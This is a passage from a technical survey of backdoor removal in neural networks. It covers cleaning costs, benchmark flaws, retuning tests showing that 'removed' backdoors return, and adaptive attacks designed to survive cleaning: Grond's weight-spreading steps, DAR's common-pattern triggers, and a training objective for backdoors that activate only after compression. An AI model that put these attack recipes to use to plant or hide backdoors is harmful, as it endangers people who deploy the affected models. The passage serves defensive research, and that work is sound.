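Benchmarks usually measure the accuracy lost to cleaning only on backdoored models. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also measured it on models without a working backdoor. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so they gave each twin at most ten poisoned images and checked that no working backdoor resulted. They then cleaned both models the same way. They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

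The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for a patch attack on CIFAR-10. A negative number is a gain. The averages cover eleven pairs of models, except the Neural Cleanse average, which covers only the eight pairs where it removed the backdoor.

| Method | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
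| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

If a share p of the models a defender cleans have backdoors, the expected loss per model is:

p × (loss on a backdoored model) + (1 − p) × (loss on a clean model)

A leaderboard corresponds to the case where every model has a backdoor (p = 1), and in that case SAU has a lower expected loss than NAD. But if only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the expected loss is 2.70 points for SAU and 0.33 for NAD.

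But the least demanding methods, plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, often fail. Against the patch attack, every method in the table except Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor in all eleven cases. Against four other attacks, including Blended and LF, these three methods removed it in only one of 69 tests.

The losses can also be larger than those in the table. BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold using attack success, which a real defender can't measure. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold without it, ANP's loss on the twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Losses also grow when there is less clean data. Fine-Pruning took 3.79 points from a model without a backdoor when the defender had 1% of the training data, and 0.28 when the defender had all of it. These tests used only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and convolutional networks. For CIFAR-100 models without backdoors, Abad and colleagues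 reported losses of about 12 points with NAD and about 40 with I-BAU.

One way to limit the harm is to clean only the models that a detector flags, as *Trap and Replace* (2022) recommends. Its example is ABL, a defence used during training that makes the model unlearn the training images that look most suspicious. If the data is clean, the model unlearns good examples. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins. But detectors make mistakes too. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only when its own test reports a backdoor, and the test reported one in 16 of the 50 twins.

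Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench that makes cleaning seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 passes through the data, gradually lowering the learning rate. For WaNet, BPP (whose trigger is a slight coarsening of the colours) and the input-specific attack, the rate is meant to drop in steps, but the first drop comes at pass 100, when training is over. The attacks' developers trained for 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench's versions are therefore undertrained, so any cleaning method that continues the training can seem to raise accuracy.

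Changing only this schedule reversed the result. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by an average of 1.84 points with the flawed schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 with the corrected one. Giving the patch attack's twins the flawed schedule turned an average accuracy loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

TSBD's reported average rise in accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on these undertrained models. TSBD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the WaNet model trained with the flawed schedule, but lowered it by 2.6 points on the matching model trained with the corrected schedule. The defence effectiveness rate doesn't reveal this problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. How the methods rank against a single attack is largely unaffected, since they all start from the same model.

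Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) criticizes researchers for still mostly using it to judge harm to normal performance. With 43 equally common traffic signs, accuracy on stop signs could fall from 98% to 55% and lower the overall figure by only one point. A defender should therefore check each class separately, which again takes more clean images.

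### Vision transformers and models that are not classifiers

All four designs in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison are convolutional. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Some cleaning methods can't be applied to them directly. BNP, for instance, uses the statistics stored in batch-normalisation layers, which a standard vision transformer doesn't have.

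Abad and colleagues tested one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences kept accuracy high on the convolutional networks but lowered it much more on the transformer. On CIFAR-100, the transformer had the highest accuracy before any defence, at 91%, but many defences performed worst on it. Success on a ResNet is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a transformer. On ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy on every architecture tested.

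Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, differ even more from the models in the usual tests. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted four methods designed for classifiers and tested them on two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The trigger made the models output a fixed phrase. On image captioning with LLaVA, fine-tuning on clean data left ASR above 83% for five of six attacks. Fine-Pruning reduced ASR to 0.6% for the patch attack but left it at 87% for Blended. ANP and CLP left ASR above 93% for every attack on Qwen3-VL. In one question-answering test, fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but the model's score fell from 84 to 9.

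Their own method, OrthoPurify, needs the original public weights from which someone fine-tuned the suspect model. The defender subtracts them to find what the fine-tuning changed, then briefly fine-tunes the original on a few clean examples to see what an honest change looks like. Both changes are matrices, and the defender compares their main directions. Directions in the suspect change that make an angle of more than 50° with the honest ones are taken to carry the backdoor, and the defender removes them:

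W_clean = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

Here W is the suspect weights, ΔW is the change from the original, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions.

With 64 clean examples, Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Performance mostly held up, but fell by nine points in one case. The method also reduced ASR from 95% to 0% on an ImageNet classifier built on a large vision transformer, with no loss of accuracy. These results come from the method's own developers, and independent comparisons have often failed to confirm results of this kind. The method also doesn't work on a classifier trained from scratch, because it needs an earlier public version to compare with.

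An experiment on retrievers, which choose the documents that a search system passes to a language model, gives another reason for caution. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) added a second backdoor to a compromised retriever and then trained the second one away. The retriever looked cleaner in detection tests, but the original backdoor still worked.

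## Is the backdoor removed or only silenced?

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works on the current model. In most papers on cleaning, this counts as removing the backdoor. Critics reply that the link between the trigger and the target class can survive in the weights, too weak to change an answer but easy to strengthen again. Some earlier results hinted at this. After Lin and colleagues cut the ASR of an SSBA backdoor to zero, fine-tuning on clean images alone brought it back to 7.6%. Plain fine-tuning of a network pruned with ANP raised another attack's ASR from 26% to 63%.

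### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained cleaned models on data that included a few triggered images. They reasoned that if part of a backdoor remained, the model would relearn it much faster than a model that never had one. For CIFAR-10, they trained each model on 1,000 images for five epochs. The number of triggered images depended on the attack: one for Blended, two for label-consistent, five for the patch attack and ten for SSBA. The original attacks had used 2,500 triggered images. All the triggered images in the retraining set were labelled as the target class, and the rest of the set was clean, which kept accuracy up.

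The table shows ASR (%) before and after this retuning. It covers the pruning method ANP, two methods that train against stand-in triggers (I-BAU and BTI-DBF), and two that retrain on clean images alone (FT-SAM and FST).

| Model | Patch | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Cleaned with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
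| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |

Across all settings, the attack success rate (ASR) rose again by an average of about 82 points in models treated with ANP and about 85 in those treated with FST. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a user who checked only that would not have noticed the increase.

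The argument depends on the first two rows. Attackers create backdoors by training on triggered images, so a high ASR after retuning would mean little if every model reached it. The model that never had a backdoor stayed at about 8% or below after the same retuning, so the other models must have relearned the backdoor quickly because of something in their history.

That control alone doesn't rule out that any model that once had a backdoor relearns it quickly, however the defender cleans it. The model cleaned with the true trigger rules this out. It started with the same backdoor, was trained on real triggered images with their correct labels, and its ASR stayed below 5% after retuning. So the cleaning method matters, although only a defender who knows the trigger could use this one. Some of this model's resistance may also come from training directly against the trigger, since its ASR after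 retuning with the Blended image was lower than that of the model that never had a backdoor.

Min and colleagues chose the number of triggered images to keep the clean model's ASR low. They note that ten patch images instead of five would have raised it considerably. The test therefore measures a difference in how fast models learn the backdoor, and it works only over a fairly narrow range of image counts. The backdoor also didn't always return in full. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the patch attack's ASR rose only to 18% after I-BAU. But on Tiny ImageNet, ASR went back above 38% for every existing method they tested, while it stayed below 3% for the model that never had a backdoor.

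Language models show a similar pattern. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests a defence that removes backdoors from LoRA adapters. Attack success on the cleaned adapter rose from 0% to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples, while the base model and an adapter trained without a backdoor stayed at 0%. Yang and colleagues tested the vision-language model LLaVA and found that models cleaned with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained high attack success with as few as 50 poisoned samples. Models cleaned with their own method, OrthoPurify, regained it much more slowly. They didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor for comparison, so the results don't show how close OrthoPurify comes to complete removal.

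### How far cleaning moves the weights

Min and colleagues think the backdoor returns because cleaning leaves the weights too close to where they started. Their explanation uses linear mode connectivity, which compares two networks of the same design by mixing their weights:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

At t = 0 the mixture is one network, at t = 1 it is the other, and at t = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error between t = 0 and t = 1 minus the average error of the two networks. If the networks have errors of 6% and 8%, their average is 7%, so the barrier is one percentage point when the worst mixture has an error of 8%, and 53 points when it has an error of 60%. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero, which in that paper means less than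 two points.

Min and colleagues took a backdoored model as W₀ and its cleaned version as W₁. They found almost no barrier between the two for any cleaning method, meaning that error on clean images stays low along a path straight from the cleaned model back to the backdoored one. Along this path, the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered images rises from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

For existing methods, ASR had typically passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the model cleaned with the true trigger, ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and rose only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Wei and colleagues had already described plain fine-tuning as trapped in a "backdoor region". Min and colleagues conclude that better existing methods leave the region where the backdoor works but stop too early, just outside it, so a little retraining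 moves the weights back in.

The plots alone are modest evidence for this. t is a fraction of the distance between two particular models, so the same value can mean a large movement for one method and a small one for another. The plots also don't show that retuning moves the weights back along the straight line. Distance can't be the full explanation either, because FST is designed to push the last layer away from its old values and still fails the test. The weights probably have to move in directions that affect the backdoor.

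*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an older repair method that trains a similar path between two backdoored models using a small clean set. Models from the middle of the path resisted the trigger and were more accurate on clean images than models repaired by fine-tuning or pruning. The experiment started with two models trained on the same poisoned data, but someone with a suspect model usually has only one.

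### Path-aware minimisation

Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further from the backdoored model. PAM takes stand-ins from BTI-DBF, keeps their true labels and mixes them with clean images. Training starts from the backdoored weights W₀. At each step, PAM looks from the current weights W back towards W₀, moves a distance ρ in that direction, and computes the gradient there:

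d = W₀ − W

W̃ = W + ρ·d / ‖d‖₂

W ← W − η·∇L(W̃)

Here η is the learning rate and L is the error on the mixed images. PAM applies the update to W and discards W̃. If W is two units from W₀ and ρ is 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at a point a quarter of the way from W back to W₀. The backdoor is stronger there, so the stand-ins still cause errors that PAM can train on, even after they have stopped causing errors at W.

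FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a displaced point, but it picks the displacement that raises the error most. To test whether this works as well, Min and colleagues combined the same stand-ins with FT-SAM's training method. After retuning, all four attacks were back to between 92% and 100%, compared with only 3% to 8% with PAM. This is better evidence for the explanation than the plots are, because the two methods differ mainly in the direction of the displacement.

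On CIFAR-10, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which retuning raised to 4.6%. The models cleaned with the true trigger ended at 2.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, PAM's average rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

The result depends on ρ. Against Blended, setting ρ to 0.1 kept accuracy at 94.0%, but the attack's success rate returned to 33%. Setting it to 0.9 held the success rate to 0.3% and lowered accuracy to 92.0%. For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.9 for two of the attacks and 0.5 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

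### Making the network forget

PAM also depends on the quality of its stand-ins. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* that PAM fails when BTI-DBF can't reconstruct the trigger well. Their method, BI-BAU (blind inversion–backdoor adversarial unlearning), computes its disturbances differently.

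The idea comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Learning a new task often ruins a network's performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers normally try to prevent it, but here it is the goal. Zhu and colleagues treat the normal task, the backdoor and the cleaning as three tasks learned in that order. A poisoned network learns the first two together, but in a test with a patch on CIFAR-10, training on them in either order gave similar accuracy and ASR.

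To work out what the cleaning task should look like, they treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights. If the weights change from θ to θ′, the output for an image x then changes by:

f′(x) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·(θ′ − θ)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output. If the weight change is at right angles to ∇f(x), the product is zero and the output stays the same. Cleaning should therefore reverse the weight change that created the backdoor, while staying at right angles to the gradients of clean images. Both are possible only if the backdoor and the normal task use separate directions. Where they overlap, reversing the backdoor also damages normal accuracy. This is the separability problem from pruning again, in terms of directions instead of channels.

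It follows that the cleaning task should use images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but that a model without a backdoor would classify correctly. The defender has no such clean model, which is why the method is "blind". BI-BAU uses the model it is cleaning as an estimate, and alternates between two steps:

1. It disturbs clean images so that the original model gives wrong answers while the current model still gives the true label. An extra term steers each image's features towards the difference between the original and current last layers.
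2. It trains the current model on the disturbed images with their true labels, and adds two penalties.

The penalties are:

γ₂·(θ_b − θ)ᵀF_c(θ_b − θ) + γ₁ / (1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ))

Here θ_b is the backdoored weights and θ the current ones. The matrix F_c measures how much predictions on clean images depend on the weights, and F_u does the same for the disturbed images. The first penalty discourages changes to weights that strongly affect predictions on clean images. The second shrinks as the weights that strongly affect predictions on disturbed images move away from their values in θ_b. So BI-BAU, like PAM, moves the model away from its backdoored state, but it changes the weights more selectively.

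In a test on four attacks, retuning models after ordinary adversarial training brought their average attack success rate back up to 66%. With BI-BAU's additions to the training, the average after retuning was 5.5%. Most of the improvement came from the terms aimed at the backdoor, while the terms that protect clean images mainly helped accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then ran the retuning test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The table gives the ASR (in per cent) after retuning for five of them and the average for all ten. Refool's trigger looks like a reflection in glass. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't need to know the target class.

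| Cleaning method | Patch | Blended | Refool | SIG | Narcissus | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| BI-BAU | 3.6 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 33.8 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| PAM | 58.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 45.2 |
| ANP | 3.6 | 27.5 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 99.3 | 51.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 88.6 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 68.3 |
| SAU | 96.9 | 45.2 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 93.8 | 77.7 |

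Before retuning, PAM had cut the attack success rates of Refool, SIG and Narcissus to 7%, 4% and 0%, so an ordinary evaluation would have counted it as successful against all three. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between normal and backdoor features in these attacks, which BTI-DBF can't separate. The evidence for this is good for SIG and Narcissus, where the rates stayed low in models cleaned with the true trigger. It is poor for Refool, where even the model cleaned with the true trigger went back to 71%. Retuning may have taught that model the attack again.

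Including Refool also makes BI-BAU look closer to ideal than it is. BI-BAU averages 12.5% with Refool, near the 10.0% for the true trigger, but without Refool the averages are 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for the true trigger.

Individual results differ widely between the two papers. In Min and colleagues' test, the patch attack returned to 4% after PAM and 100% after ANP. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it returned to 58% after PAM and 4% after ANP. The retuning sets may have differed. Zhu and colleagues describe adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images, though this could be a typo for 2%. A smaller clean portion might make the test harsher, but it wouldn't explain why ANP did so much better.

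BI-BAU reduces accuracy more than most competing methods do. Across the ten attacks, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.8% to 36.3% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, retuning the trigger also brought the attack success rate back to 97% for SIG and 67% for Narcissus. The average for all ten attacks was 32%, compared with 4% for the true trigger. Zhu and colleagues used different settings for the attacks they expected to be hard, including a learning rate five times as high. As with PAM, a defender would have to choose the settings without knowing the attack.

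### Measuring what remains

Retuning shows how quickly a backdoor comes back, which is only an indirect sign of what was there beforehand. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside the cleaned network instead. In each layer of the backdoored model, they selected the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. They then compared how those neurons responded to triggered images in the backdoored model, the cleaned model and a model that never had a backdoor. Their measure of similarity, S, is centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two networks represent a set of images in the same way. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) averages the result over N layers:

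BEC = (1/N) Σₗ [Sₗ(cleaned, backdoored) − Sₗ(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − Sₗ(clean, backdoored)]

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If a layer of the cleaned model has a similarity of 0.8 to the backdoored model, and the clean model's layer has a similarity of 0.4, the cleaned model's layer scores (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

Many cleaned models had a high BEC despite an ASR near zero. BEC was especially high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer, whereas the other three resemble adversarial training and change more of the network. They also revived backdoors in cleaned models without changing the weights, as did Min and colleagues. But this doesn't by itself show that a backdoor remained, because the approach in *Breaking the False Sense of Security* also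 worked 62% of the time on models that never had one, compared with 79% on cleaned models.

A high BEC doesn't necessarily mean that a dormant backdoor remains. A cleaned model inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, so the two would probably respond more similarly than two separately trained models even if the backdoor were gone. A sticker can also change a network's internal activations without affecting its answer.

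A low BEC doesn't mean that the model is safe. When Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU, they computed a rescaled BEC over the last ten convolutional layers. Against WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU both scored 0.18, yet retuning raised the attack's success rate to 96% after SAU and only 13% after BI-BAU. Against SSBA, SAU scored 0.04 and BI-BAU 0.19, but retuning raised the success rate to 74% after SAU and only 7% after BI-BAU. The retuning test seems more useful than BEC for comparing methods. A defender can't run either on a suspect model, since both require the real trigger.

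### Models that stay fixed and models that users adapt

Someone who cleans a road-sign classifier, installs it and never trains it again has little reason to worry about retuning, because nobody will train the model on triggered images with the wrong labels. For this user, ASR after cleaning matters most, and a method such as FST may be a better choice than one that loses six points of accuracy to resist retraining. Some risk remains, because researchers have revived backdoors in models without retraining them.

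The risk is greater for someone who adapts the cleaned model to new signs. If the new data comes from the same source as the old, it may contain the same trigger, and a single Blended image among 1,000 was enough to mostly restore some backdoors. But an attacker who can poison the new data could also plant a backdoor in a model that never had one. In the patch test, five images restored the backdoor in cleaned models, and ten would have had a considerable effect on a clean model. A leftover backdoor therefore lets the attacker use fewer poisoned images, but for the patch attack the difference is only a handful.

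Adapting a model with clean data may weaken its backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a user who fine-tunes a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones, without any separate step to remove the backdoor. The patch backdoor faded slowly, and a backdoor written directly into the weights disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data.

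Nguyen and colleagues found that some malware classifiers drifted back towards their backdoored state during cleaning when the clean set was larger. This happened with methods that restart part of the network from random weights, though FST improved with more data. They suggest that harmless programs can share features with the trigger, so training on them can reinforce the backdoor. The retuning experiments don't show whether clean data alone can do this, because they all include triggered examples. But fine-tuning on clean images alone did strengthen the remaining backdoor in Lin and colleagues' SSBA test and in the network pruned with ANP, so it is worth cleaning a model again after adapting it.

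## Attackers who prepare for cleaning, and what can be proved

Most of the attacks used to test cleaning methods are older than the methods, so the attacks' designers could not have prepared for them. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Every cleaning method assumes something about backdoors, and the attacker only has to build a backdoor that violates that assumption.

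### Spreading the backdoor through the weights

Pruning works best when the backdoor channels stand out. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested ten standard attacks with their real triggers. In each case, a few channels reacted to the trigger far more than the others, and zeroing them stopped the attack while accuracy stayed high. These results support the separability hypothesis better than Lin and colleagues' did, although only someone with the trigger can choose channels this way.

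Their own attack, Grond, removes these conspicuous channels during training:

1. The attacker uses a substitute model to compute one faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class. On CIFAR-10 it changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.
2. The attacker adds the pattern to training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct.
3. After each pass through the data, the attacker scores every channel for sensitivity, as CLP does. Where CLP would prune a channel, the attacker overwrites its weights with the layer's average.

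The third step keeps destroying any channel that stands out, so the backdoor has to form from many small contributions during training. The table shows ASR after cleaning, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF used 2,500 clean images, CLP used none, and the other methods used 500.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
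| Fine-Pruning | 71.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
| ANP | 1.1 | 0.3 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| CLP | 49.0 | 0.5 | 97.8 | 87.9 |
| RNP | 13.8 | 58.0 | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0 | 99.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 80.1 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 93.9 |
| FST | 13.1 | 100.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 13.1 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

Grond's success rate never fell below 80%, or below 77% with a tenth as many poisoned images. Part of this strength comes from the trigger, since Narcissus, which uses a similar trigger but has no control over training, stayed above 90% under five of the nine methods. The overwriting step also matters. On InceptionNeXt, a newer network design, FT-SAM cut Grond's success rate to 2% without that step but left it at 92% with it.

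Xu and Koffas also pruned Grond's channels in order of their response to the real trigger, which weakened the backdoor but also lowered clean accuracy. Even a defender who had the trigger could not have pruned away this backdoor without that loss.

An attacker can also concentrate a backdoor in too few neurons. DFBA writes a backdoor into a single neuron in each layer except the last. Fine-Pruning cut its success rate to 0.03%, but the rate was still 100% after either I-BAU or BTI-DBF. For each of the twelve older attacks in the study, at least one of the nine methods cut the success rate to 24% or less, so running methods from different families one after another might be worthwhile. The study doesn't test such combinations, and it doesn't include SAU or PAM.

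Grond requires the attacker to control the training run, so it is a risk for models from an untrusted supplier but not for models that an honest laboratory trained on poisoned data.

### Triggers that clean images already contain

Retraining relies on clean images never setting off the backdoor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, break this assumption by choosing a trigger that is already common in ordinary photographs. Their attack, DAR, examines one feature φ(x) of each image. In one version, the feature is the 4-by-4 block of pixels in the bottom-right corner. In the other, it is the image's coarse variation in brightness and colour, taken from the centre of its frequency spectrum. The attacker then looks for the value that the most images come close to:

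p* = argmin over p of the ρ-quantile of d(φ(x), p)

Here d is a distance, and the ρ-quantile is the radius around p that contains a fraction ρ of the images. The attacker relabels the images within the smallest such radius as the target class, without changing any pixels. To attack a new image, the attacker replaces its corner block or coarse variation with p*.

A test of DAR used distillation on ImageNet, with clean images and a new student network that shared no weights with the backdoored teacher. A backdoor could therefore reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. A patch trigger worked 99% of the time on a ResNet-50 teacher but only 0.1% on its ResNet-18 student. The corner version of DAR still worked 96.2% of the time on the student, and the frequency version 96.7%. With a smaller teacher and student, those rates were 94.8% and 99.0%.

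The backdoor also passed to students trained on different images. Both versions worked every time with photographs from COCO, another large collection. ASR fell to zero when the researchers used 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target class. They conclude that the backdoor survives only if the student's images include enough examples of the pattern. That is plausible, but a student trained on 50 classes may have had no output for the target class.

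The evidence on cleaning is less clear. With 1% of the training data, five methods left the frequency version with an attack success rate of at least 99.8% on ResNet-50. On ResNet-18, plain fine-tuning cut that rate to 3%, though accuracy fell from 68% to 55%. CLP removed the corner version from both networks, but the researchers chose its pruning threshold by looking at the attack success rate, which a defender can't do. SAU left the corner version at 99.8% on ResNet-50, but it also left an ordinary patch at 99.5%, so that result is weak evidence about DAR.

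Lee and colleagues suggest that the frequency version is hard to remove because its pattern is much more common in some classes than in others. Removing the model's response to that pattern could then damage features it needs for those classes.

Yet such a backdoor leaves evidence in the clean set, because the model should misclassify correctly labelled images that happen to contain the pattern. Relabelling 5% of the images for the corner version lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points, and relabelling 3% for the frequency version lowered it by 2.1, about what one would expect if the model misclassified nearly every image with the pattern. Such a model would assign 30 to 50 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs to the target class, when a typical ImageNet class should get about one, and a defender could find this by counting predictions. The attacker could relabel fewer images. On ResNet-18,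 the frequency version worked 99.7% of the time with only 1% relabelled, but even that might give the target class ten times its normal share.

True labels can also weaken the backdoor during distillation. In the main tests, the student's training gave the teacher's answers a weight of 0.7 and the true labels 0.3. With equal weights, the corner version's success on the smaller student fell from 95% to 53%, but the frequency version's stayed at 95%. Methods such as BCU use only the suspect model's answers, so they lack this correction.

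### Backdoors that appear after compression

A defender who cleans one copy of a model may deploy another. Phones and small devices often run compressed models. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few values, 256 in the common 8-bit form. Pruning for compression removes the channels with the smallest weights. An attacker can train a model so that the backdoor works only after one of these steps:

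min over θ of { L(θ; x, y) + α·L(θ; x̂, y) + λ·[L(Q(θ); x, y) + β·L(Q(θ); x̂, t)] }

Here θ denotes the original weights, Q(θ) the compressed weights, x̂ the triggered version of image x, y its true class and t the target class. The constants α, β and λ balance the terms. The first two terms train the original model to classify both images correctly. The bracketed terms train the compressed model to classify the clean image correctly and the triggered one as t.

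Rounding can make such a difference because many small errors can add up in one direction. Suppose a unit has weights of 1.4, 1.4 and −2.6, and the trigger sets all three of its inputs to 1. The unit's output is 0.2. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes it to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked 0.4% of the time. After they compressed the model by pruning half of its channels, the trigger worked 99.99% of the time. A defender who tested the original model with the attacker's actual trigger would have found nothing wrong.

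Existing detection tools may not work on compressed models, which limits the obvious precaution of compressing a model before inspecting it. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted an ordinary patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model and a traffic-sign model, then ran five detection methods at different levels of precision. At full precision, Neural Cleanse flagged both models and the other four methods flagged neither. After 8-bit quantisation, all five methods missed both backdoors, which still worked more than 99% of the time.

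This result probably reflects the software more than quantised backdoors themselves. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse needed a mask of size 216 for the target class, compared with a median of 282. In the 8-bit model, it returned 27.9 for every class, which suggests that the search had no usable gradient. For their 4-bit test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but calculated at full precision, and Neural Cleanse then found the traffic-sign backdoor again. It missed the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but 4-bit rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 91% to 53%. A defender could test an 8-bit model the same way by loading its rounded weights into an ordinary full-precision network.

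Pandey and Ye advise running defences before quantisation. Defences run then would miss a backdoor that appears only after quantisation. They also recommend testing the exact configuration that will run, and doing both covers more cases than either alone. Their experiments test detection, so they don't show how well cleaning works on a compressed model.

### Lowering the target class's score

Yang and colleagues propose Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), which is meant to remove both ordinary backdoors and those that appear after compression. The defender applies it to the original model. LMR first identifies the target class by making a copy of the model unlearn the clean set and picking the class that the damaged copy favours. It reportedly picked the right class in every test, including those with dormant backdoors.

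Cleaning then takes two stages. The first lowers the score of the suspected class c on clean images of other classes, until it is at least m₁ below the highest competing score:

L₁ = max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + m₁)

Here z_j is the score for class j before the network converts scores to probabilities. Two further terms keep the model accurate on the other classes: the usual classification error, and a penalty when the true class doesn't lead its closest rival by at least 0.5. The classification error leaves out images of class c, so the model may stop recognising that class for a while.

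The second stage finds the final layer's input features whose weights for class c changed most during the first stage and disconnects them from that layer. It then fine-tunes on the whole clean set to restore accuracy on class c.

The first stage follows from a simple argument. Suppose that a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and that the trigger moves the two scores 8 points closer together. The gap of 7 isn't enough, and the model answers "speed limit". With a gap of 10, the same trigger would fail. In general, if the trigger changes an image's final features by v, the shift is at most:

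‖w_c − w_b‖ · ‖v‖

where w_c and w_b are the final-layer weights for class c and its strongest rival. A gap larger than this on every image would block the trigger. The defender can't calculate the limit, though, because v depends on the trigger, and the researchers chose m₁ = 3 because it worked.

A figure in the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* fits this argument poorly. In the backdoored model, the gap on clean images was typically already 6 to 8, and the trigger still overcame it, so a minimum gap of 3 can't be what stops the trigger. The supplement also shows that the trigger's effect on the features shrank during the first stage, which seems a better explanation. Still, the size of m₁ did matter in a test with a deliberately low learning rate, where raising m₁ from 1 to 10 lowered ASR from 70% to 5%.

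The table gives ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 after cleaning. For the last three columns, the researchers cleaned the original model and measured ASR after compressing it. In the second quantisation attack, the attacker trains on a clean model's output probabilities instead of labels. MNP is a pruning method that ranks neurons by magnitude, and EFRAP corrects the direction of rounding.

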